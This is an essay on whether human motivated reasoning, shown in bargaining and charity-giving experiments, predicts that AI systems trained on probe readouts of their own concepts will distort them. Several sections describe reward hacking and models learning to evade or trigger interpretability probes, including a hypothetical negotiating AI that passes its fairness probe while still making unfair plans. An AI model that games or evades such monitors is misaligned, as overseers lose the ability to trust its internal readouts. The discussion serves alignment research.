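# Motivated reasoning in people as a precedent for locally distorted evaluative concepts in learning systems

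## The argument from human bias and the claim it answers

In motivated reasoning, a person favours support for a conclusion they want and discounts what counts against it. This can affect almost any judgement, such as whether a division of money is fair, whether an investment is risky, or who is to blame for a crash. Most people judge such matters tolerably well when they have no stake in the answer, but psychologists have long argued over what happens to their judgement when they do.

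Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished the wish to reach a correct conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, from the wish to reach a particular one. Kunda argued that people cannot simply adopt a conclusion they favour, but look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer and accept the conclusion only if they find one. Bias enters through the search for that justification. For example, someone who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, build a theory about why people of their temperament do well, and never notice that their memories could also support the opposite conclusion.

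Motivated reasoning in people bears on a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. AI systems learn versions of the evaluative concepts people use to judge things, such as fair, risky, honest and blameworthy. Under the proposal, designers could reward a system according to one of its own evaluative concepts. Critics expect such training to spoil the concept or the measurement of it. Defenders answer that a concept the system uses everywhere will be hard to distort, because distorting it would make the system worse at everything else. People seem to be a counterexample, since they also use the concept of fairness everywhere but seem to distort it in own-case judgements, where the judge has a stake.

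### From a concept to a reward

A modern AI system learns largely by prediction. During training it receives, for example, the beginning of a sentence and predicts the next word. A procedure called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the system in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nobody gives the system a definition of fairness, but a great deal of text concerns wage disputes, divorces and children sharing a cake, and a system that predicts such text well must track which arrangements people would call fair. The pattern of internal activity that tracks this is the system's concept of "fair". It belongs to the world model, the part of a learning system that represents and predicts how things are.

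The pattern is hard to find because a learned world model comes without labels. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* lists this among the unsolved difficulties as "ontology identification", the problem of working out which internal variables, if any, correspond to a human being or to human values. The usual tool is a probe, a small detector that researchers train on a system's internal activity. They collect descriptions of arrangements that people have labelled fair or unfair, run the system on each, and record the activity as a long list of numbers, h. Then they fit a second list, w, so that the weighted sum w·h is high for the fair arrangements and low for the unfair ones. This sum is a readout, a measurement of internal activity that is treated as showing how far a concept applies. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, see probes as useful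 training signals as well as detectors, because they can reward a good internal process and not only a good output.

Suppose a company uses such a system to negotiate the division of profits with a partner firm. For each plan p that the system forms, the designers compute

R(p) = T(p) + λ·r(p)

where T(p) is the share of the profits that goes to the company, r(p) is the readout of "fair", rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much fairness counts. Take λ = 1. An even split earns 0.5 for the share and, say, 0.9 for fairness, 1.4 in all. A 70–30 split in the company's favour earns 0.7 and 0.3, which makes 1.0. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that makes a system more likely to repeat what earned reward, will favour the even split, and nobody has had to write down what fairness is.

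Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works from neuroscience, uses "behaviourist" in *Reward Function Design* for rewards that depend only on visible actions and the state of the world. Under such a reward, punishment for stealing is the same as punishment for getting caught stealing, and Byrnes expects systems to learn to avoid getting caught. A reward based on the system's own concept could instead penalize a plan before any victim has noticed anything. Byrnes had earlier sketched such a design, in which a system scores each plan partly by how well it matches the concept "the humans will remain in control".

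Byrnes also claims compassion as a precedent in nature (*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026). He argues that because a person feels bad merely from believing that a distant friend is suffering, something in the brain must compute reward from the content of a learned model.

### What reward pressure does to the readout

A higher fairness readout would also raise the designers' sum, even if the plan didn't change. If the readout for the 70–30 split rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the plan would earn 1.6 and beat the even split. Reward pressure is the tendency of training to change a system in whatever way raises its reward, and the formula doesn't distinguish a fairer plan from one that only registers as fairer.

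*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) explains why the second route may be the easy one, using the example of a probe for reward hacking, which means earning reward by cheating at the task. The behaviour probably involves activity throughout the network, but the probe measures only one direction. Gradient descent takes a long time to rebuild large circuits and very little to rotate one representation slightly. In the negotiating system, a small shift of the activity along w would raise the readout, while any part of the network that draws on the concept from other directions would work as before. The readout would then no longer measure the concept, even though the concept was intact.

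Objections of this sort have made the approach disreputable. Byrnes quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training on such measurements "The Most Forbidden Technique", arguing that developers need them to detect misbehavior and will lose them by training on them. Both men had in mind detectors of bad thoughts, but a detector of good thoughts has a similar weakness, because a model can learn to trigger it without having the good thoughts.

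Training can also exploit gaps between the concept and the readout without changing either. In a footnote added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes described a system that already has two deceptive plans, one that sets off a deception probe and one that does not. If the undetected plan occurs by chance, the reward will make it more frequent. A plan that only partly evades the probe could also earn some reward, and training could then improve on it. In this way, the negotiating system might settle on a contract made unfair by a clause the probe misses.

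### The capability-entanglement reply

According to the capability-entanglement reply, a concept needed for many tasks resists reward pressure because distorting it would damage performance. One commenter on Byrnes's post asked him whether the brain's reading of its own concepts might be robust simply because an accurate model of what others feel is useful in so many other parts of life. The commenter added that nobody had tried very hard to build probes such that a system that is easy to monitor also does well in training.

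A second commenter proposed an engineering response. The designers would recompute the probe from the system's current activity throughout training, and the training calculation would take that recomputation into account. Simply shifting the representation would then gain nothing, because the probe would follow it. The probe could still fail if the system came to encode fairness in a form that no weighted sum can pick up. The commenter doubted that training would often lead to this, since it would have to complicate the system's internal structure for no gain in ability.

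The reply can be made stronger than it was in either comment. The negotiating system needs its concept of "fair" to predict whether the partner will sign, whether the staff will walk out and whether a court will void the contract. If the concept is distorted so that a 70–30 split counts as fair, the system will expect signatures that do not come. Restricting the distortion to the system's own plans does not obviously help, because those are the plans whose consequences it most needs to foresee. The restriction also requires an extra mechanism to recognise the system's own plans and switch the concept for them, whereas proposing an even split requires nothing new.

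The concept can also stay unbent even if bending it is possible, as long as bending it earns less than planning fairly. With the numbers above, the bent concept earns 1.6 per negotiation and the even split earns 1.4. If partners always accept an even split but refuse the lopsided one with probability q, the bent concept earns 1.6 − 0.7q, which is less than the even split earns once q exceeds 2/7. On those assumptions, ordinary commercial resistance would keep the concept from bending.

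The arithmetic also shows that the reply depends on corrective feedback, here the partner's refusal, which makes a wrong judgement harm whoever made it. Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Beliefs*, observes that few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong, while motivated reasoning flourishes in politics, where an inaccurate belief does the believer no direct and immediate harm. Judgements of fairness only sometimes get such feedback. A partner with other offers will refuse a bad split, but one who has no alternative, or who never sees the accounts, will sign it, and the system then suffers nothing from its error. The reply is also much weaker for a probe that follows one convenient direction than for a readout tied to the structure the system computes with, since only disturbing the latter would do the system much harm.

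Researchers disagree about how hard a local exception would be to learn. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy follows naturally from the way brains learn to predict reward and requires no special evolved ability. Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains readily attach entirely different feelings to situations that share features, much as a person can like feta and dislike tofu. Their disagreement is about feelings toward situations, not beliefs about them. Still, if Byrnes is right, the similarity between "our 70–30 split" and "their 70–30 split" gives little assurance that a learning system will treat the two alike.

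### The rejoinder in four premises

The argument from human bias grants that concepts are useful and denies that usefulness protects them where it counts. It needs four premises:

1. People keep a competent general judgement of fairness, risk and blame.
2. Incentives bend their judgement of their own case.
3. The bend lies in the judgement and not only in what they say.
4. Systems trained by reward resemble people in the relevant respects.

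If all four hold, a system could use an excellent concept of "fair" to predict disputes between strangers and a distorted one to judge its own plans. One well-documented human exception would be enough to refute the claim that wide use always protects a concept. A more careful claim is that wide use makes a concept hard to distort, so distortions are small or rare. Evaluating that claim also requires considering the size of the human effect and how much corrective feedback people had.

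A distortion in someone's judgment is local only if they are generally competent at that kind of judgment. Someone who overrates their own share of the housework may just be bad at estimating housework, in which case they would overrate a stranger's share too.

The claim about incentives has been the most disputed. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s showed they could reinterpret every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning in purely cognitive terms. People might draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible given what they already believed, not because they wanted them to be true. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, finds the evidence for a motivational contribution compelling but describes the debate as "far from settled". The distinction matters for the alignment argument. A person who sees all of their own effort and half of a colleague's will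 claim too much credit even if they want only the truth, and that error would be weak evidence about the effects of reward.

People also lie strategically. A negotiator who calls a 70–30 split fair while knowing it is not has an undistorted concept of fairness and a motive to lie. The proposal to read a system's internal activity is partly meant to get around such lies, so a human study that recorded only public claims would not be evidence against the proposal.

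The comparison between people and machines is the least tested of the four, and Byrnes's writings support arguments both for and against it. In *Foom & Doom 2* he argues that the competence of brains comes entirely from reinforcement learning, whereas that of today's language models comes largely from imitating text. If so, the human precedent would fit a system better the more of its ability comes from reward. On the other hand, he holds that brains keep beliefs and desires in separate systems, so that reward does not directly rewrite what a person believes. Ordinary training of a language model has no such separation, so reward can alter the same weights that hold the concept. If people distort their judgements despite this separation, a system without it has less protection against the same distortion.

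*Valence & Beliefs* also discusses whether future AI will engage in motivated reasoning. Byrnes's answer is "yes, but maybe it doesn't matter too much". A system that can choose what to read and which lines of thought to pursue can steer its thinking away from unwelcome conclusions, and he suspects that a system without this ability will never do innovative science at a human level. But he also expects a sufficiently capable system to recognize that accurate beliefs are useful and to learn habits that correct for the bias, as careful people do. This is reassuring about the negotiating system only where accurate beliefs about its own unfairness are useful to it.

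### The exchange of February 2026

Byrnes disagreed with the commenter's suggestion that the brain's method is robust. He did not think it was "that robust even in humans", and he said the usefulness of the concept was beside the point. If a readout has been bypassed, "there would still be an accurate model", but whatever computes the reward would not have access to it. Beliefs would still work, but their connection to desires would weaken or vanish.

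Byrnes's main example was the social behaviour of many autistic adults, as he interprets it. He suggested that their innate reactions to things like eye contact are so strong that, from early childhood, they learn unconscious ways to avoid triggering them. In his account, they still understand perfectly well that another person is angry, but they don't have the snap reaction. He offered this as his own view and cited no experiment, so the example illustrates his claim but does not establish that this happens.

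The commenter conceded the point, then asked how to isolate beliefs from desires in an artificial system so that reward could change only the desires. Another participant had proposed gradient routing, which confines a training update to chosen parts of a network, but had admitted that it was unclear whether a network has separate parts for beliefs and desires. A further commenter doubted the precedent itself. This commenter thought that brains might compute rewards from a model of where objects are in space, but probably not from anything as complicated as caring about other people's mental states.

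Byrnes's answer and the four-premise rejoinder both appeal to human failings, but they are different objections. In Byrnes's answer, the negotiating system still represents the 70–30 split as unfair, but the reward no longer reflects this. In the four-premise rejoinder, the system comes to represent its own 70–30 split as fair. A better probe might fix the first problem but not the second, because in the second case the probe would correctly measure the system's judgement.

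### Where a distortion could sit

"People judge fairness in their own favour" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

| Where the distortion sits | In the negotiating system | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The general concept | It classifies 70–30 splits as fair for anybody | Verdicts on strangers' cases move as well |
| The application to one's own case | It classifies a 70–30 split as unfair between strangers and fair when its own company gets the 70 | The same facts receive different verdicts with and without a stake |
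| The evidence attended to | It would judge correctly, but its planning seldom takes in the partner's costs | Records of what the judge looked at or remembered; a gap that closes when everyone must weigh the same facts |
| The report | It represents the split as unfair and its messages describe the split as fair | A gap between what the judge says and what the judge does when accuracy pays |

General drift is a change in the general concept that affects every case, including those in which the system has no stake. Local distortion is an error confined to cases where a reward or stake applies. Designers could catch general drift by testing the system on strangers' disputes, but that test would miss a local distortion because the system has no stake in those disputes.

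Misapplying a concept is hard to distinguish from gathering biased evidence, because someone can reason honestly from a biased search and still reach a biased verdict. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which sympathy for a suffering person can fail to arise. An onlooker may not think about the person at all, may fail to see them as a person, may see them as an enemy, may see them as unimportant, or may wrongly believe they are doing fine. The first leaves every concept intact, but the second misapplies the concept of a person. In a clearer case of misapplication, which Byrnes invents in *Valence & Beliefs*, someone who likes religion in general but dislikes Scientology redraws the category to exclude it, declaring that Scientology "isn't really a religion".

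The judgement itself may have more than one stage. In Rigoli's model, a person first forms an unconscious, unbiased estimate of how probable a hypothesis is, and then, also unconsciously, picks the belief with the highest expected value. In one of his examples, the person estimates the probability of dramatic climate change at 0.2. Accepting the hypothesis is worth 10 to them if it is true and 2 if it is false, so the expected value of accepting it is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, while denying it is worth 2. The person therefore sincerely believes a hypothesis that they unconsciously estimated to be only 20% likely. If a learning system worked like that, the result of reading its concept would depend on whether the probe had found the sound estimate or the unsound belief built on it.

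How much the human evidence counts against the proposal depends on where the bias occurs. Biased reports count for little, since the readout doesn't rely on what the system says. Biased attention counts for more, because the readout could accurately reflect the system's judgement and still be high for a plan whose victims the system never considered. Bias in applying the concept to one's own case would be the most direct precedent. Showing it in people requires changing only their stake in the outcome while holding constant the facts and their incentive to speak honestly.

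## Bargaining experiments that assign people to opposing sides

Practising lawyers tend to predict that their own clients will win. This could be bias, but lawyers also have some choice about whom they represent, and they are more likely to take on claims they think are strong. Experimenters can rule out this second explanation by assigning people to sides at random and giving everybody the same documents. The two groups then have the same facts and, on average, the same ability and prior opinions. Chance can produce a small gap between the groups' average judgements but rarely a large one, so a large gap almost certainly comes from the assigned role.

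*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) explains why such a gap counts as bias even when nobody knows the right answer. If one group puts a plaintiff's chance of winning at 60% and the other at 30%, at least one group must be wrong, because the case has only one true probability. The comparison does not show which group is wrong. Perhaps only the plaintiff's side is biased, or perhaps both sides share some other error and their roles push them apart.

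Identical documents also rule out unequal information, the innocent explanation for people who claim too much credit for shared work.

### Fair pay and fair wages

In 1979 the psychologists Messick and Sentis asked people to imagine that they had worked ten hours on a task and someone else had worked seven, or the other way round. The seven-hour worker had received $25, and participants had to say what the ten-hour worker should get. The average answer was $35.24 among people who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker and $30.29 among those who imagined someone else in that role.

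Equal hourly pay would have come to $35.71. The people who had supposedly worked longer therefore came very close to proportional pay, while the others came about halfway between that and an equal $25 each. Both rules are respectable, and Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, report Messick and Sentis's suggestion that people who contribute less lean towards equality and people who contribute more lean towards proportion. On that account, people can reach a convenient answer without misunderstanding "fair", because they can choose between more than one standard of fairness.

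In a 1974 experiment, Van Avermaet found a similar pattern with real money. Participants filled in a questionnaire and then divided $7 between themselves and another person. Those who had worked twice as long and completed twice as many sections as the other person kept $4.68, almost exactly their proportional share. When the other person had done twice as much on both counts, participants kept $3.33, just under half, although their proportional share was only $2.33. Thompson and Loewenstein point out that nobody had told the participants to take a fair share, so some may simply have wanted the money.

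Their own experiments measured judgments of fairness directly. In the first, 42 business students played either the union or the management of a small steel company. Both sides read the same five-page description. Before exchanging offers, each student privately wrote down a fair wage "from the vantage point of a neutral third party". The average was $10.61 for the union side and $10.46 for management. Grades depended on the wage the students negotiated, not on these estimates, which the other side never saw, so a student had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

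Under the rules of the exercise, fifteen cents was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. Strikes lasted 7.4 days on average, and a seven-day strike cost the union $595,000 and management $1,435,000. Pairs who disagreed more about the fair wage had longer strikes, by about 1.4 days for each extra ten cents of disagreement. The disagreement accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in strike length.

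In the second experiment, 180 participants bargained over teachers' salaries, with $25,000 as the even split. Before bargaining, those playing the teachers' union put the fair salary at $25,250 on average and those playing the education board put it at $24,895. The gap was about half as large among pairs who gave their estimates only after bargaining. Thompson and Loewenstein also gave some pairs a page of background to the dispute, which 28 outside readers had rated as favouring neither side. Union players who read it named a higher, and so more partial, fair salary than those who did not, $25,273 against $25,122, but the board players' estimates did not reliably change.

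### The mock lawsuit

Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993) studied the question in a legal dispute in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, and the same four researchers developed the experiment further in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). One participant played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and another played the car driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, abridged from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had the same pages. A Texas judge had also read them and set an award of $30,560, which the researchers kept secret.

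*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the 1995 procedure. Before negotiating, each participant writes down the settlement that a neutral third party would consider fair and a best guess at the judge's award. A guess within $5,000 of the true award earns a $1 bonus, so a participant who deliberately skews the guess risks losing the bonus.

The pair then bargain over $10, with each dollar representing $10,000 of the claim. The defendant holds the money at the start. They have thirty minutes, divided into six periods, and at the end of each period both submit offers simultaneously. If the offers overlap, the case settles at the midpoint. If not, each side owes $5,000 in legal fees and they try again. If they haven't settled by the end of the sixth period, the judge's award takes effect and each side's fees total $25,000.

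Those fees make failing to settle expensive. A pair who agreed on the judge's figure at the first attempt would leave with $3.06 for the plaintiff and $6.94 for the defendant. A pair who never agreed would get the same award but lose half of the $10 to fees, $2.50 each, leaving the plaintiff with $0.56 and the defendant with $4.44.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs nevertheless predicted awards almost twice as large, on average, as defendants did. In the paper's own experiment with the same case, among the 26 pairs who bargained in the usual way, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by an average of $21,783, more than two-thirds of the actual award, and only 65% of pairs settled. When the pairs who received a corrective exercise are included, the average gap was $6,562 among pairs who settled and $41,800 among those who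 did not.

The cost of deadlock is a form of corrective feedback, but it comes only once, after the participants have made their judgements. Babcock and colleagues doubt that repetition would help much. To learn from it, a litigant would have to go to trial repeatedly, do worse than expected each time, and blame their own predictions rather than a series of unfair judges. Experience may even increase over-optimism. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), the only people who were over-optimistic about the outcome were those playing roles they had extensive experience in. That finding also counts against the idea that any role will bias anyone.

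### Learning one's role before or after reading

Biased predictions might accompany failed negotiations without causing them, because stubborn people might both overrate their case and refuse reasonable offers. The 1995 experiment tested this by varying when participants learned their role. Some learned it before they read the case, made their two estimates and negotiated. Others learned it only after they had read the case and made their estimates, just before negotiating. Stubborn people should have been equally common in both groups.

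Pairs who had known their roles from the start settled less often. Autor adds that the timing of learning one's role no longer seemed to matter once the analysis accounted for differences in how the two sides saw the case, as one would expect if timing affected settlement through those perceptions.

The timing result suggests that the role matters most during reading, when people decide which witness to believe and how much each point counts. Both groups entered the negotiation with the same facts and the same stake, but the people who learned their role late settled more often. If a stake could bias judgement at any moment, they would have revised their view of the case on the spot and bargained as stubbornly as the others. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review these experiments along with a field study of teachers' unions and school boards, and conclude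 that the bias results from selective evaluation of information.

The late group's results may have another explanation, because its members not only read the case without a role but also wrote down two numbers, which they may have been reluctant to abandon. The hypothesis behind the experiment, as Autor gives it, covers both explanations: it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

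Researchers have also disagreed about which part of the evaluation goes wrong. After the salary negotiations, Thompson and Loewenstein gave the participants who had received the background page a surprise test of how many facts they could recall from it. They recalled an average of 4.18 facts favouring their own side and 3.52 favouring the other. Board members whose recall was more lopsided also named lower salaries as fair. But when participants rated the importance of the facts they had recalled, they gave the two sides' facts equal weight. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because teachers who had not received the page still put the fair salary above the even split.

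Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, reran the lawsuit in a computer laboratory and reached the opposite conclusion about weighting. In their analysis, self-serving weighting of the legal arguments explained the entire effect of knowing one's role early. The two findings may be compatible. Thompson and Loewenstein collected ratings only for facts that people remembered, and they acknowledge that a negotiator may have discounted an unwelcome fact while reading it and then forgotten it. The 1995 lawsuit used a fixed list of sixteen arguments, eight for each side, so participants rated even the arguments they had dismissed. But they did so after negotiating, and their ratings could partly reflect a negotiation that had gone badly.

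The replication also weakened the timing result. Participants who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis shifted most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still regard the replication as successful and attribute the Bayesian result to the smaller effect they found under tighter laboratory control. The direction of the timing effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain, and it is a weak basis for any precise account of when bias enters. This doubt about how timing affects settlement does not extend to the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions.

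### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

If the problem comes from what people consider, getting them to consider more should help. Babcock and colleagues tested this with 98 business students at the universities of Chicago and Pennsylvania, who bargained over the same accident for points towards their grades. After learning their roles and reading the case, half of the students also read a short note. In it, the researchers warned that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling, and asked the students to list the weaknesses in theirs.

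| | Usual procedure (26 pairs) | After listing weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's predicted award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average number of periods to settle | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Individual pairs who had listed weaknesses still disagreed about the award, but the defendant was now about as likely as the plaintiff to predict the higher figure. The students had evidently been able to see the flaws in their own case but had not looked for them. This fits selective attention to evidence better than a distorted concept. If a negotiating AI system had the same fault, its designers might do more good by making it list a plan's disadvantages for the partner before judging the plan than by improving the probe for "fair".

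Besides prompting a search, the note told plaintiffs that awards often fall below their expectations and defendants that awards often exceed theirs, so a student could have adjusted the guess without rethinking anything. An earlier trial counts against this explanation. When the researchers only told disputants about the bias, neither the bias nor the settlement rate changed, because people expected their opponent to be biased and thought themselves immune. The samples were also small. The remaining gap of $4,676 has a standard error of $6,091, so the data are consistent both with no bias and with a gap of more than $16,000.

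Spamann tried a gentler remedy on law students who had just argued one side of a case. He told half of them in a message that they had been advocates and that he now wanted their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer". The message had no detectable effect on their predictions. Telling people to be neutral seems to do little once they have read the case as partisans.

### A role without a reward

Spamann's experiment also raises the question of whether these biases depend on a reward. Over six semesters, 391 students at two leading American law schools took part in mock Supreme Court arguments about *U.S. v. Newman*, an insider-trading case. In each group of three, one student represented the government, one represented the defendant, Newman, and one sat as a justice. Afterwards, each student predicted the winner in an anonymous survey. More than half of the government's advocates predicted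 a government victory, compared with fewer than a fifth of Newman's, and the justices fell in between.

In most semesters the students had received their roles no more than forty minutes earlier. In one semester they had them five days in advance, and the gap was smaller. Spamann did not randomly assign preparation time, so other differences between the semesters could explain the smaller gap, but the result does not support the idea that bias builds up with time spent on one side.

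Spamann calls these results "role-induced bias" rather than "motivated reasoning" because earlier experiments had found that the bias persists after people give up the role, and with it any motive to favour a side. Another possible explanation is that people try to fit the evidence into a coherent story, and the role only determines which story they start with. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon and colleagues in which people's own verdicts leaned towards their assigned role and their reading of the evidence shifted to support it.

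The argument from human bias requires that incentives distort judgement, but a person assigned to a side usually has a task as well as an incentive. The plaintiff in the mock lawsuit stands to gain money and also has to prepare one side of an argument. If preparing the argument is enough to cause the bias, the experiment is weaker evidence about reward pressure than it first appears. Bias that persists after the motive is gone may still have been caused by it, because someone who read the testimony selectively in order to win will still have a selective picture of the case after the contest is over.

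### Outsiders as a neutral baseline

Dezső and Loewenstein (2019), in *Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations*, used coin tosses to give students in Budapest a stake without giving them a side to argue, and also asked outsiders what would be fair. Each participant first labelled five simple pictures for a chance at 1,500 forints, a little under five euros. In some pairs, a single toss decided which of the two would be paid, so one person's gain was the other's loss. In other pairs, each person had a separate toss, so a loser who faced a winner had not lost to that partner.

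Both members of the pair then took a quiz, and their earnings went into a common pool that they had to divide. Before bargaining, each stated what their fair share would be. Each could earn a 300-forint bonus if their answer came within 10% of the average given by five outside spectators, who knew what each person had won in the toss and earned in the quiz and had no stake in the division.

The table gives each fair share as a multiple of the person's own quiz earnings, so a value of 1 means the person receives exactly what they contributed.

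| Who judged | Loser's share, single toss | Winner's share, single toss | Loser's share, separate tosses | Winner's share, separate tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player concerned | 1.35 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.98 |
| Outside spectators | 1.54 | 0.57 | 1.06 | 0.96 |

After a single toss, the losers thought they deserved some compensation and the winners thought the toss was irrelevant. Their combined claims exceeded the pool, and 22% of these pairs failed to agree, compared with 7% of the winner–loser pairs who had separate tosses. The spectators' answers suggest that the bias was mainly on the winners' side, though comparing only the players would suggest that both sides were biased. The winners claimed almost twice what the spectators would have given them, while the losers asked for less than the spectators thought fair. After separate tosses, the players' claims were much closer to what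 the spectators thought fair, with the losers claiming slightly more.

Random assignment is important to this interpretation. In an earlier experiment in Vienna, Gächter and Riedl (2002, *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining*) also asked bargainers what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair, but they gave the larger claim to those who scored higher on a general-knowledge quiz. People who do well in quizzes may believe more strongly in rewarding performance, so a gap between high and low scorers' fairness judgments would be harder to attribute to their stakes.

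The spectators are also an imperfect standard. Only 23 of them judged the single-toss case, they were somewhat older than the players, and people dividing other people's money may be more generous than fairness requires. Their answers give an estimate of how people of roughly the same background judge when they have nothing to gain.

The results from the spectators and from the justices in Spamann's classroom don't show that a biased individual is otherwise a good judge. The justices' predictions indicate what the advocates would have thought, on average, without a side to defend. But the Supreme Court declined to hear *Newman*, so nobody can check whether those predictions were accurate. Plaintiffs and defendants who had listed the weaknesses in their own cases roughly agreed with each other on average, but this doesn't show that they agreed with the judge.

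Comparing groups also cannot distinguish a local distortion from general drift. A participant who spends half an hour as the injured motorcyclist may overvalue that one claim, or may come to think that injured motorcyclists in general deserve more. Either change would produce the same gap between plaintiffs and defendants. To tell them apart, researchers would need to have each participant judge a stranger's accident as well as their own.

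## Experiments that compare judgements made with and without a stake

Experimenters have compared the same people's judgements with and without a stake most thoroughly in studies of risk. In studies of fairness and simple arithmetic, they have mostly compared separate groups, which reveals less about any one person.

### Risk as an excuse for not giving

Donors tend to give less when their gift might achieve nothing. This could be ordinary caution or a convenient excuse to keep the money. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) separated the two explanations by having 100 Stanford undergraduates choose between payments to themselves and payments to the American Red Cross. Every student made every kind of choice, so the comparison is within each person.

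Exley first measured how much each student cared about the charity, the Red Cross, when the payoffs were certain. Each student made sixteen choices between $10 for themselves and a sum for the charity, which rose from $0 to $30 down the list. X is the sum at which the student switched to choosing the charity. The median X was $16, and a student with that X values $16 for the Red Cross as much as $10 for themselves.

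The students then valued lotteries that paid either $10 to the student or $X to the charity with probability P, and otherwise paid nothing. For each lottery, the student worked through a list of choices between the lottery and a certain payment, which rose from one choice to the next. The point at which they switched to the certain payment showed what the lottery was worth to them. In half of the lists, the lottery and the certain payments went to the same recipient, so the student never had to choose between their own gain and the charity's. In the other half, one went to the student and the other to the charity.

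The table gives the average value of a lottery with a 50% chance of paying out, as a percentage of its prize.

| Lottery | No trade-off between self and charity | Trade-off between self and charity |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the student | About 50% | About 60% |
| Pays the charity | About 50% | About 40% |

The students treated a risk to the charity almost exactly as they treated a risk to themselves when there was no trade-off. When there was one, they discounted the charity's lottery more and their own less, and both changes favoured keeping the money.

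Even a 5% risk had a large effect. When the alternative is a certain payment to the charity, a student with an X of $16 who responds as the average student did would value a 95% chance of $16 for the charity at 92% of the prize, or $14.72. At the student's own exchange rate, that is equivalent to $9.20 for themselves. But when the alternative is money for themselves, they would value the same lottery at only $6.80. They would therefore keep $8 if offered it, although their other answers imply that the charity's lottery is worth more to them.

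Individual results varied a good deal around the averages. The valuations of 65% of the students in the main analysis shifted in a self-serving direction, by between just under 1 and 42 percentage points. Some of the other students responded to risk in the same way whether or not their own money was at stake.

The lists stated the odds, so the students didn't need to estimate them. Their choices differed in how heavily they counted a known risk against a payment. If the negotiating system behaved like this, its world model could predict the chance of harm correctly, but the system would judge whether that chance was acceptable based on who would bear the harm. However, a student who gave too much weight to the charity's risk lost nothing by it, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that harm whoever misuses them.

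*A Model of Justification* (2020) gives a formal account of Exley's pattern, which no single stable set of preferences can produce. A person might regard several attitudes to risk as defensible and act selfishly whenever one of them supports it. For example, they could use caution to justify keeping a certain $8 when the charity's payment is risky, and a greater tolerance for risk to justify keeping their own lottery when the charity's payment is certain. Neither attitude is a mistake in itself, but switching between them in this way is a bias. Messick and Sentis's participants may have done something similar when they chose between equal and proportional pay.

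### Whether the measurement creates the effect

Some students may have doubted that the experimenter would run the charity's lotteries honestly, or that the Red Cross would spend the money well. Exley argues that such doubts cannot explain why students also became more tolerant of risk in their own lotteries. Exley also ran a version with another student in place of the charity. Only 29 of its 44 participants gave usable answers, but the pattern was the same and, if anything, stronger.

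The format of the lists could also cause errors, because a fixed lottery on one side of the page can make people more willing to take risks. This should affect lists with and without a trade-off alike, so Exley's comparison between them should largely remove the effect. It is harder to rule out that people generally find it difficult to weigh their own money against someone else's. *I Choose For You* (2026) describes a design by Chakraborty and Henkel (2025) that addresses this kind of problem by matching social choices with similarly uncertain tasks that involve no other person. But difficulty alone does not obviously explain why errors would favour the chooser in both kinds of lottery.

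The most serious problem is that X may be too low by the time participants reach the lotteries. Suppose a student says at the start that $16 for the charity is as good as $10 for themselves, but would want $20 for the charity by the time they reach the lotteries. If they value money in proportion to the amount, the charity's prize is now worth only $8 to them, a fifth less than Exley assumes, while their own prize is worth a quarter more in charity money. They will seem to be using risk as an excuse even if they are just less generous than their first answers suggested. These shifts are close in size to those in the table.

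As precautions, Exley kept the students from knowing that their first answers would set the charity's prize, and rounded X up to the next step on the list. The rounding makes the charity's prize slightly too attractive, which works against the finding, but rounding by at most $2 would not fully offset an error of $4.

Better evidence comes from how the students ranked the lotteries. A person with stable preferences should rank two lotteries in the same order whether they value them in their own money or in the charity's, even if X is wrong. Yet 42% of the students changed their ranking. When answering in their own money, they valued a 95% chance of the charity's prize below a 95% chance of their own prize. When answering in the charity's money, they valued the charity's lottery at least as highly as their own. A mistaken X could not explain these changes, though careless answers could explain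 some of them.

Exley's main analysis leaves out 42 students whose X is unknown because they would not give up $10 even if the charity received $30. When Exley includes them as a robustness check and sets their X at $30, the effect becomes much larger. Exley suggests that more selfish people may make more excuses, but the larger estimate may simply reflect selfishness. Someone who would want $60 for the charity before giving up $10 will look as if they are discounting the charity's $30 by half even when there is no risk.

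### Weaker and uneven replications

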